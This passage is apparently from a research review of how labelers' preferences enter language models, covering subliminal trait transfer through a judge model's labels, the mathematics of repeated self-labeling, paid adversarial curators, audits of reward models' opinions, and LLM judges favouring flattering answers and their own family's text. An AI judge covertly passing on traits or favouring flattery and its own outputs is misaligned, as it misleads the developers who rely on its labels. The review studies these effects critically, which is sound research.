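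After DPO on the judge's labels, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control model. When the researchers reversed the labels, it fell by 7.9 points. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats or lions, and in some cases a second round of labeling strengthened it. But the labeling differed from normal judging. For each list, Magistrali and colleagues calculated how much more probable it became when the judge was instructed to love the animal, and they labeled the lists with the largest and smallest increases. This removes nearly every influence on the labels except the judge's bias.

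In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train students on scores that reflected all of the judge's preferences, of which its preference for one animal was only a small part. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, and found transfer in 17. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful settings, the animal the student named when asked was hardly ever different from the one it named before training. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. They also report that judges that preferred rude or harsh answers could pass on that preference in the same way.

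### Whether a person's labels do the same

The limited evidence suggests that an annotator's politics don't enter a model through unrelated labels, such as comparisons of recipes or holiday plans. Ali and colleagues tested whether the choice of which group's toxicity ratings to train on also affected a model's emotional awareness, and the reverse. They found no significant effect in any of the three comparisons, even though the two qualities overlap. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness almost as much as training on the emotional awareness ratings did.

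In a small test, researchers used DPO to train one model each on PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each model was trained on about 600 preference pairs, taken only from conversations in which participants could talk about anything. The researchers then compared each model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country. No model was reliably closer to its own country. All four, including those trained on Chilean and Mexican ratings, were closest to American and British opinion.

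This test deserves little weight. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 pairs may be too few to shift it. The work appeared in a forum post that the forum's automated filter rejected, so it has had less scrutiny than the other studies here. The test can't rule out a small effect, and the effects between models are small too.

No study has directly compared how fully labels from people and labels from models pass on the labeler's values, but there are reasons to expect a difference. A model with a slant applies it in the same way to every pair, however dull, while people are less consistent. A judge built from the same model as the student may also favor exactly the answers that move the student toward the judge's preferences. A person's reactions have no such connection to the student's weights.

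On the other hand, the experiments with models were set up to make transfer easy. Their judges were instructed to think constantly about one animal, which is a much stronger and simpler trait than a leaning toward one party. And when the labels concern a contested matter, a person can convey a view without a hidden channel, because the answers themselves contain the opinion. For example, an annotator can convey opposition to smacking toddlers by always rejecting answers that permit it.

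A fair comparison would use annotators with known opinions and, for each annotator, a model trained to share those opinions. The annotator and the model would label the same pairs, some about contested questions and some about neutral ones, and identical students would be trained on each set of labels. If a gap between the students appeared only with neutral pairs, and only when the judge model and the student came from the same model family, developers could avoid most of it by choosing a judge from another family. They couldn't do this with self-labeling, because the judge and the student are the same model or closely related ones.

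## What repeated self-labeling does to a preference, in theory and in tests

A preference from the seed can influence every round of a model's self-training. Theorists have worked out what happens if that preference stays fixed. There are fewer tests on language models, and they suggest that the preference often changes during training.

### How a mild preference adds up

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures for each prompt. The user enlarges a favorite, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets for training later models. Choosing which outputs to keep is called curation. The mathematics is the same if a reward model does the choosing.

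Let p(x) be the probability that the current model gives answer x. A curator sees K answers from the model and picks one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options, each answer's chance is proportional to its weight $e^{r(x)}$, where r(x) is its reward. The next model trains only on the picks, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that it reproduces them perfectly. Its probability of giving answer x is then

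$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\; E\left[\dfrac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}\right]$

where E is the average over all the rivals x₂ to x_K that the model might produce. When K is large, the sum in the denominator comes close to K times the model's average weight, so K cancels out:

$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,\dfrac{e^{r(x)}}{E[e^{r}]}$

Answers with more than the average weight become more common, and the rest become rarer.

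In an invented example, parents ask a model about smacking a toddler, and it is equally likely to advise against it (answer A) or allow it (answer B). The seed annotators preferred A by 60 to 40. A reward model has learned that preference exactly and gives A 1.5 times B's weight, so each round of self-training multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.5. After one round, A's share is 60%, which matches the annotators. After five rounds, the ratio is about 7.6 and A's share is 88%. After ten, they are about 58 and 98%.

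A's share grows because the labeler keeps applying a mild preference to answers it has already filtered. That preference is no stronger in the tenth round than in the first, and the labeler has made no mistakes.

With two candidates per choice the growth is slower, because both are often the same answer and the preference has nothing to decide. If A's share is p, both candidates are A with probability p², and one of each appears with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case A wins 60% of the time. The next share is

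$p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$

This takes A from 50% to 74% after five rounds and 89% after ten. A labeler that applies a 0.5 threshold and always picks A when it can would increase A's share much faster. Even with only two candidates, A would reach 75% after one round, 94% after two and 99.6% after three.

### Which kinds of variety disappear

With many candidates, the update also determines how the model's average weight changes:

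$E_{\text{next}}[e^{r}] = E[e^{r}] + \dfrac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{E[e^{r}]}$

The average weight rises as long as the weights vary, and it rises faster the more they vary. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any K of two or more. Because the average can't exceed the highest weight available, the gains must shrink toward zero, and so must the variation. In the end, only answers with the top reward remain.

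Answers that tie for the top reward keep their relative proportions, so the loop removes only variety that affects the reward. But the reward may depend on things it wasn't meant to measure. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500, using a classifier's output as the reward. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to generating airplanes, as expected. The researchers then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favor any class, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly uneven.

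The same could happen with text. For example, if a reward model wrongly learned to give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, enough rounds of self-training could remove the topic from the language model's answers.

Ferbach and colleagues also point to a case where a narrow group's taste has already spread through curation. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions is a set of ratings of AI-generated images. According to its documentation, the raters lacked diversity and came mostly from rich Western countries. A reward model trained on those ratings then selected AI-generated images for LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset for training image models. The case doesn't show the group's preferences growing stronger over repeated rounds.

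### Why ten rounds equal a weak penalty

If the reward stays the same, t rounds with many candidates multiply an answer's original probability by its weight t times:

$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$

Preference training with a reward model has a solution of the same form. It seeks the highest average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

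$p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$

The two expressions match when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking and retraining are equivalent to one complete run of preference training with β = 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues used for Spread Preference Annotation. In theory, such a run could take answer A from 50% to 98%, though a real run usually ends well before reaching the best possible model.

If a developer measures the penalty from the latest model each round instead of the original, the changes add up, and even a strict penalty can let the model move far from where it started. With a fixed reward, three complete runs at β = 0.1 give the same result as one run at about 0.033.

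Amplification is therefore no proof of self-labeling, as the single-pass survey experiments of Liu and colleagues also showed.

### What fresh data changes

Developers can slow the process by mixing in data that nobody has selected by preference, such as human-written answers or answers from the original model. New labels from the same annotators would not slow it, because the annotators would apply the same preference again.

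In the smacking example, suppose half of each round's training data is fresh and split evenly between A and B. With many candidates per choice, A's share then settles at about 59%, instead of approaching 100% as it would without fresh data. If only a tenth of the data is fresh, A's share settles at about 87%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove both parts of this in general. With fresh data in every round, the average weight stays above its starting value, so the preference still has an effect. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the fresh data, provided that curated answers make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, that is less than a quarter. Above this level, the model may still stay close to the fresh data, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. In the CIFAR-10 test that rewarded confidence, two thirds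 of the data was real, and the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

Fresh data pulls the model toward the balance in that data. If the original model leaned toward B because of its pretraining, using its answers as fresh data would preserve that leaning.

### When annotators disagree outright

A 60/40 vote for A over B can mean that every annotator slightly prefers A, or that 60% of them always want A and 40% always want B. A reward model trained on the pooled votes for this pair gives the same scores in both cases. Over repeated rounds of self-labeling, however, the two cases can lead to very different models.

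Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, keep the preferences separate. Before each choice, they draw one of two reward functions at random, r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, the update becomes

$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\left[q\,\dfrac{e^{r_1(x)}}{E[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\dfrac{e^{r_2(x)}}{E[e^{r_2}]}\right]$

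This can protect a minority's favorite answer. As the answer becomes rare, the average weight under the minority's reward falls, so the answer gains more whenever a minority member chooses. The model can then settle on a lasting mixture of answers.

The number of candidates makes a large difference. In the smacking example, let 60% of choices come from annotators who always pick A if they see it, and 40% from annotators who always pick B if they see it. An annotator who wants A gets it unless all K candidates are B, and an annotator who wants B ends up with A only if all K are A. The next share of A is

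$0.6\left[1-(1-p)^K\right] + 0.4\,p^K$

The table compares this with the case where everyone has the same mild preference. A's share then approaches 100%, whatever the number of candidates.

| Candidates per choice | Same mild preference: share of A after 10 rounds | Absolute preferences: share at which A settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 100% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% |
| 4 | 96% | 68% |
| Very many | 98% | 60% |

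With two candidates, the formula for absolute preferences simplifies to p + 0.2p(1 − p), the same as for a shared mild preference. Even people who would never choose A can't keep B in the model, because they see too few pairs that contain B.

When B is rare, with a share of b, it appears among K candidates with a probability of about Kb. If its supporters make a fraction m of the choices, its next share is about mKb, so it recovers only if m × K is greater than 1. With four candidates, the number Yuan and colleagues used, a minority of 25% or less would lose its answer completely. A 10% minority would need more than ten candidates to keep its answer.

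Milder opinions are also harder to preserve. Suppose there are many candidates, but members of each group pick their own side only 75% of the time when they see one of each. A then settles at 70% instead of 60%. If they pick their own side 60% of the time or less, B disappears. In general, if both groups feel equally strongly, the minority's odds of choosing its own answer must exceed the ratio of the majority to the minority. A 10% minority must therefore choose its own answer more than 90% of the time.

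### How far the stable mixture can be trusted

Falahati and colleagues prove that the mixture lasts, but their proof relies on several assumptions. They assume that rewards have upper and lower limits, that the model starts with some probability of giving each side's best answers, and that no answer is close to the best for both sides. They also assume that answers that aren't among either side's best lose ground in every round, that the number of candidates is very large, and that each new model reproduces the selected answers perfectly.

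They also require the two sides' preferences to be far enough apart. Let κ be an upper limit on how much weight one side gives the other side's best answers, relative to its own. If κ is the same for both sides, the first side's final share lies between

$\dfrac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \quad \text{and} \quad \dfrac{q}{1-\kappa}$

For q = 0.6 and κ = 0.1, this is between 56% and 67%. As κ approaches zero, the share approaches q.

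Falahati and colleagues describe the result as a fair compromise because, under stricter assumptions, it also solves a standard bargaining problem in which each side's influence equals its share of the choices. But the developer sets those shares, and the mathematics can't establish whether they are fair. If five contractors do half the labeling, their preferences count for half.

In a simulation with simple two-dimensional data and 100 candidates per choice, the final mixture closely followed q. A test on CIFAR-10 was less reassuring. The researchers rewarded two classes of picture, chose the reward for one of them with probability q, and retrained for 25 rounds. They measured variety with a score that is 0 when all pictures belong to one class, 0.69 when two classes are equally common, and 2.3 when all ten are.

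| Share of choices made with the less frequent preference | Final variety score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.113 |
| 30% | 0.036 |
| 40% | 0.791 |
| 50% | 1.098 |

With a 30/70 split, the pictures were about as uniform as with a single preference. If only the two rewarded classes remained, a score of 0.036 would mean that the minority's class made up less than 1% of the pictures, whereas the theory predicts about 30%. Using too few candidates could cause this, since a 30% minority disappears with three or fewer, but imperfect retraining could also contribute. In a separate simulation, the researchers tested different numbers of candidates and found that results hardly changed above 256. The smallest number they tested was 16, well above the two or four candidates in the pipelines of Kim and Yuan.

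Another CIFAR-10 test used three ready-made reward models for image quality. When the researchers left one of them out of the mixture, variation in its scores fell to roughly the same level as with a single reward. Mixing preferences therefore preserved variation only for those in the mixture, which is a problem for any group missing from the seed annotators.

Falahati and colleagues also retrained a small Qwen language model for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 continuations, and they selected among these using a reward model for helpfulness, a safety classifier, or both equally often. Selecting for one quality alone improved it but reduced the other, while selecting for both kept both competitive. The mixed version also had more varied wording, with about 60% of its two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for the others. This is encouraging, but the test covered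 only an even split. Also, one answer can be both helpful and safe, but no single answer can satisfy people with opposite views on smacking.

### Curators who want to do harm

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* treats a lasting disagreement as a success. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, use the same update and treat the disagreement as an attack. In their model, a company pays people to pick bad answers on a competitor's website so that the competitor's next model will be worse. These people make a fraction φ of the choices, using a reward s, while genuine users have the reward r. With many candidates, the genuine users' average weight changes to

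$E[e^{r}] + (1-\phi)\dfrac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{E[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{s}]}{E[e^{s}]}$

The covariance in the last term is positive if genuine users and attackers tend to like the same answers, and negative if they tend to like opposite ones. If it stays positive, the model still moves toward what genuine users want, even though attackers make some of the choices. If it is negative, the last term counteracts that movement, and the model may stop short of genuine users' favorite answers or move away from them.

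In the smacking example with absolute preferences and many candidates, A stops at 60%. Falahati and colleagues would call that preserved diversity, and Wei and Zhang would call it a successful attack. Which description fits depends on whether B's supporters are parents with a sincere opinion or people paid to cause damage, but both groups may give identical labels.

When the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee that the average weight stays above its level in the real data, even when developers add more real data. The weight may not fall below that level, but developers can't rely on fresh data alone to correct for a group whose choices conflict with everyone else's.

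### Models that train on one another

Few developers train only on their own model's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyze two models that each train on real data and on curated and uncurated outputs from both. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if each model's share of real data is high enough. Under that condition, the gap between a model's final score and the score it would have reached on real data alone grows at most in proportion to its share of synthetic data. The proof assumes that the training objective has a single lowest point, which isn't true for large language models.

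They also argue that more human curation can make a model fit its users' preferences less well. In their example, a text model writes captions that an image model turns into pictures. Curation changes the captions in a way that should raise the text model's score, but the image model's response more than reverses the gain. The example is flawed because, with the numbers given, repeated retraining would never reach the stable state it describes. Part of any deviation from that state grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each pass through both models.

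Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this example. In a separate simulation of two models, curating one model's data improved both when they influenced each other weakly. When the influence was strong, curation still helped that model but lowered the other's score. A seed could therefore affect a model whose developer never saw the seed, and not necessarily in the direction the seed's annotators wanted.

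### When the labeler changes too

All these results assume that the preferences stay the same throughout. In self-labeling, each round of training can change them.

The extreme case is a model that rewards whatever it already tends to say. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies such a loop, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. If we put this reward into Ferbach and colleagues' update, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square of its old one. A model choosing between answers A and B that gives A 60% of the time would give it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Annotators would influence the result only by determining which answer is more likely at the start. If they favored A and their seed raised it from 30% to 45%, later rounds would still move the model toward B.

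Tests on real models suggest that self-labeling can be much less orderly. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 on about 3,400 examples from Open Assistant and then had it label its own answers. In each round, the model wrote five answers to every prompt and ranked them by how much more probable training had made each one, the same signal that Kim and colleagues used. The researchers then trained it with DPO on the top and bottom answers. They measured average accuracy on five sets of questions about science, mathematics and social situations. The last column of the table shows the results for their modified method, also called CREAM.

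| Rounds of self-labeling | Standard method | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

With the standard method, a weaker Llama 2 model fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in only two rounds.

Wang and colleagues blame errors that accumulate because the model must pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good. Rankings of the same answers by successive versions of the Llama 3 model hardly agreed. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement averaged −0.22 in the first comparison and −0.08 in the second. The two versions chose the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, compared with the 5% expected from random ranking.

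CREAM measures this agreement and softens the labels when it is low. Agreement then rose to 0.46 and 0.84. However, the method averages agreement over all prompts and softens every label by the same amount, so it treats a pair on which people hold firm and opposite opinions like any other pair.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found inconsistency even within a single version of a model. They trained a Mistral model with the self-grading method of Yuan and colleagues and read its preferences in two ways, from the grades it wrote and from the changes in its answers' probabilities. The two methods disagreed on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third, close to the 50% expected by chance. Switching from one method to the other would therefore reverse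 about half the labels, even with the same model and seed.

Such a labeler doesn't match the theory, because a preference builds up over rounds only if the labels consistently favor it. Labels that change from round to round may just make the model worse. But Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measured rankings over whole sets of prompts, and neither team tracked opinions. A model could rank five similar answers to a mathematics problem almost at random and still consistently reject answers that permit smacking. The models were also small, at about seven or eight billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model agreed more with human rankings after two rounds of self-labeling, so a stronger labeler may be more consistent.

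### Whose leaning the loop enlarges

Research on how people pass on knowledge offers another reason to doubt that the annotators' preference will be the one that grows. In iterated learning, one person teaches a second, who teaches a third, and so on. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) reports that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains in 1932 to reveal people's hidden biases. If every learner starts with the same prior beliefs and updates them using Bayes' rule, the first teacher's influence gradually fades until what learners are taught reflects only those prior beliefs.

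In an invented example, seed labels train a model to choose answer A 60% of the time, while the pretrained model chooses it 30% of the time. Each new model starts from the pretrained model and learns from 900 examples written by the previous one. The pretrained leaning counts as much as another 100 examples, so each round preserves, on average, 90% of the gap between the current share and 30%. After ten rounds, about 35% of the original gap remains, and the model chooses A about 40% of the time. The seed labels' influence fades because no labeler is selecting answers that agree with them.

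More data per round slows the fading. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* proves that steadily lengthening the training sessions can prevent it in some settings. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory to language models by fine-tuning them on text from earlier generations. Each generation learned from 50,000 passages, which slowed the growth of the models' own biases but didn't stop it. Some features didn't change steadily in one direction, so simple amplification doesn't describe every change. The study measured linguistic features, not opinions.

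When a labeler does select the answers, the result may depend on both the seed and pretraining. Christian and colleagues tracked reward models built on Llama and Gemma during training on identical preference data. The difference in the values the models favored narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. A self-training loop that used one of these reward models would keep applying its remaining pretraining bias along with the annotators' preferences.

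*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) has the closest test of how political opinions change over repeated rounds. The researchers trained models on political tweets, had them write new ones, and trained the next generation on those, starting each generation from a fresh pretrained model. The tweets stayed political but drifted from strong partisanship toward neutrality, the opposite of amplification. However, the loop contained no preference labels, so nothing favored one side's tweets in each round.

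### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary who labels the seed and then follow the model's opinions through several rounds of self-labeling. The idea that self-labeling amplifies a few annotators' values therefore rests on theory and on tests involving images, writing style, helpfulness and accuracy. Kim and colleagues used three random seeds, but GPT-4 had labeled all of them, so their study doesn't show the effect of changing the annotators.

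A direct test could use two groups of annotators with opposite views on some question, such as physical punishment. Both groups would label the same answers, and each group's labels would train a separate copy of the same model. Each copy would then label its own answers and retrain on them for five or ten rounds. After each round, the researchers would ask both models newly worded questions about punishment and questions about unrelated subjects. If self-labeling strengthens the annotators' preferences, the two models should move further apart. If it pulls the models back toward the views they learned in pretraining, they should move closer together. If errors accumulate, both should get worse at ordinary tasks.

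The test would also need a comparison in which the original annotators label new answers in every round, with the same number of labels and the same training. Repeated selection can enlarge a preference even when people make every choice, as the example with two candidates shows. The test would show that replacing the annotators adds to this effect only if the gap between the self-labeling models were larger than the gap between the human-labeled ones.

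## Whose opinions released reward models and chatbots express

An audit starts with a finished model, whereas a training experiment starts with known preferences and traces them into a model. Researchers measure the opinions in the finished model's answers and look for the people who share them, which they can do even when the developer has published nothing about its annotators. But a match with some group doesn't show how the model came to express that group's opinions.

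### Comparing a chatbot with survey respondents

The standard method comes from OpinionQA. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls. For each question, they compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people in a group who chose it.

The comparison takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that answers "A fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "Not at all". The Wasserstein distance W captures this by counting how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the agreement score for a question is

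$1 - \dfrac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$

and the overall score is the average across questions. In an invented example, a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four options. A model that is certain of the first option has a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so it scores 0.67. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83. The score therefore favors a model with no opinion over one that always gives the group's most common answer.

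The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model with pretraining only, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. Both are long obsolete.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

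In this study, OpenAI's models with human feedback best matched the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people, while AI21's model with human feedback still resembled the pretrained ones. People often cite the study as evidence that human feedback made models more liberal, which is true in relative terms, at least for OpenAI's models. But text-davinci-003 had lower scores than davinci for every group in the table, with the smallest drop for liberals.

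Much of the fall came from overconfidence. The model typically gave more than 99% probability to one option, while real groups are divided. Its answers were close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, but it approved of Joe Biden with over 99% probability, and few groups of Democrats would approve at that rate. The controlled experiments showed that ordinary training on mixed survey answers can produce a similar exaggeration. The model's leaning also varied by subject, and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

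Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the best-fitting groups resembled InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that their method had identified the annotators, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. The resemblance is also incomplete, because the published survey of InstructGPT's annotators didn't ask about politics or income, and few respondents were American.

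### Auditing the reward model directly

A chatbot's answers also depend on its instructions and on training to refuse some requests. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided this by auditing seven openly released reward models, mostly in 2024. Elle converted the scores r for a question's options into shares:

$P(\text{option } i) = \dfrac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

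Overall agreement with respondents depended mainly on the model. On questions from PRISM, it ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for one of the Open Assistant project's models. The ranking of groups by agreement was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The models tended to match the opinions of Southerners, people with little formal education and people with incomes below $30,000 best. They matched those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly.

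This is almost the reverse of the pattern in text-davinci-003, and it is hard to attribute to annotators. The models' training labels came from varied sources, and the developers of Ultra and Starling, at least, relied heavily on labels from language models. Open Assistant's volunteers were mostly young men, as far as its survey shows, so they are an unlikely source of opinions typical of Southerners with little schooling.

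The scoring method may explain part of the pattern. If a reward model's scores barely differ between options, its shares are nearly even, and an even spread fits a divided group better than a united one. An even spread would score 0.83 with the group that split 40/30/20/10, but only 0.70 with a group that split 70/10/10/10. People with extreme views may agree with one another more, which would lower their scores against such a model. An auditor could check this by scoring an even spread against every group and seeing whether the same ranking appears.

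Elle also tried to shift the reward models toward particular groups with prompts. One kind of prompt added a short biography, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third added a survey question and answer that revealed the group. None reliably brought the models closer to the group's opinions, and most models matched them better without a prompt. A likely reason is that reward models learn only to score answers, not to follow instructions about playing a role as chatbots do. Prompts also failed to remove stereotypes. They made two of five models more likely to score a stereotyped sentence above one that contradicted the stereotype, and made one model less likely to.

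### What reward models pick up from their data

For a closer look at what reward models learn, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained their own on PRISM and Community Alignment. They repeated the training on 25 different subsets of each dataset, so that each preference pair was part of the training data 20 times and absent five times. The memorization score for a pair is

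$M = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$

A high score means that the model predicts the person's choice well only if it has already seen that choice.

The models memorized easy pairs most, where the person had rated one answer far above the other. This lowers the training error but teaches the models little about close or contested cases. On PRISM, the score depended most on which chatbots had written the two answers. The reward models had learned to recognize the style of popular chatbots and had to memorize the cases in which someone preferred an unpopular one. They also predicted that people would prefer longer answers and answers that complied with the request, and had to memorize the exceptions.

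On Community Alignment, the models were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education when those people were missing from the training data. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. They wrote about the same subjects as everyone else and had similar English skills, so it is unclear what set their choices apart. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations, and the scores are noisy because there were only five held-out runs per pair. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can have high average accuracy but predict poorly for people whom recruiters reached late or not at all.

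A reward model can also learn something its annotators did not intend. For *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten released reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Each vocabulary held between about 128,000 and 256,000 words and word fragments. The models gave terms for some groups of people, such as "Black people" and "Jews", lower scores than would be expected from comparisons made by visitors to a public website. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If annotators reject hateful answers, and those answers often name the groups they attack, a model may learn to penalize the names as well as the hatred.

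### When the model and people want different things

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such departures for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models and three LLM judges then compared the two versions. For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote counted as the human choice.

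On average, the trained models somewhat preferred answers with more of a given feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less of it (−0.12). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The LLM judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

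The training labels may have slightly biased the reward models in this direction. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The difference between 65.5% and 89.5% doesn't show that the reward models amplified the preference in the labels, because other differences between the answers can outweigh the formatting in ordinary training pairs.

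The results for jargon and vagueness are better evidence that the models departed from human judgment, though they may not have departed from the judgment of their own annotators. The people in the test hadn't labeled the training data. That data came from an earlier Skywork collection that combines several datasets, and some of the collection's labels didn't come from people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their general benchmark scores did not suffer, but their disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap.

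### Judges that favor familiar writing

An LLM judge can also disagree with people because it favors its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of self-preference.

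That number probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so many of the votes against it may have been careless or close calls, and even an impartial judge would often disagree with those.

A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's, by replacing the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, the cause was poor judgment rather than self-preference. On average, poor judgment accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by four earlier studies' methods, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

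The remaining bias varied by model. On one set of everyday requests, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave its own inferior answers a 41.4% chance of being better, but gave other models' equally poor answers a slightly higher chance. Among larger Qwen models, the bias that remained after this correction grew with size, from 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion. It was 22.9 points for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

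Judges also favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families. No judge saw its own answers, and the researchers kept the answers fixed while changing the judge. Answers from Yi, a Chinese model family, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for other families would have shown almost no bias, because Yi's answers were weaker. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and accounting for human verdicts didn't reduce it.

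Familiar wording seems to explain much of this. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues included this in their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity caused it. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of their judges favored predictable text even when another model had written it. This would explain why hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 study of medical answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also lean slightly toward text from their base models, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

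In self-training, such a bias could make each round's answers more typical of the model, regardless of what the seed annotators wanted. The risk depends on the labeling method. Kim and colleagues score an answer by how much training has raised its probability, so text that was already probable before seed training gets no automatic advantage. Yuan and colleagues used written grades, which don't correct for that earlier probability. None of these self-preference tests measured whether judges favor familiar opinions as well as familiar wording.

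### Separating the possible causes

If an audit finds that a chatbot agrees most with liberal graduates, the cause could be pretraining, the annotators, their instructions or an LLM judge. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model | Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical data |
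| Instructions | The guidelines for judging | Yuan and colleagues gave one model two different rubrics |
| Annotators | The people who label | Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings |
| LLM judge | The judge | Awuni and colleagues had four model families judge the same answers |

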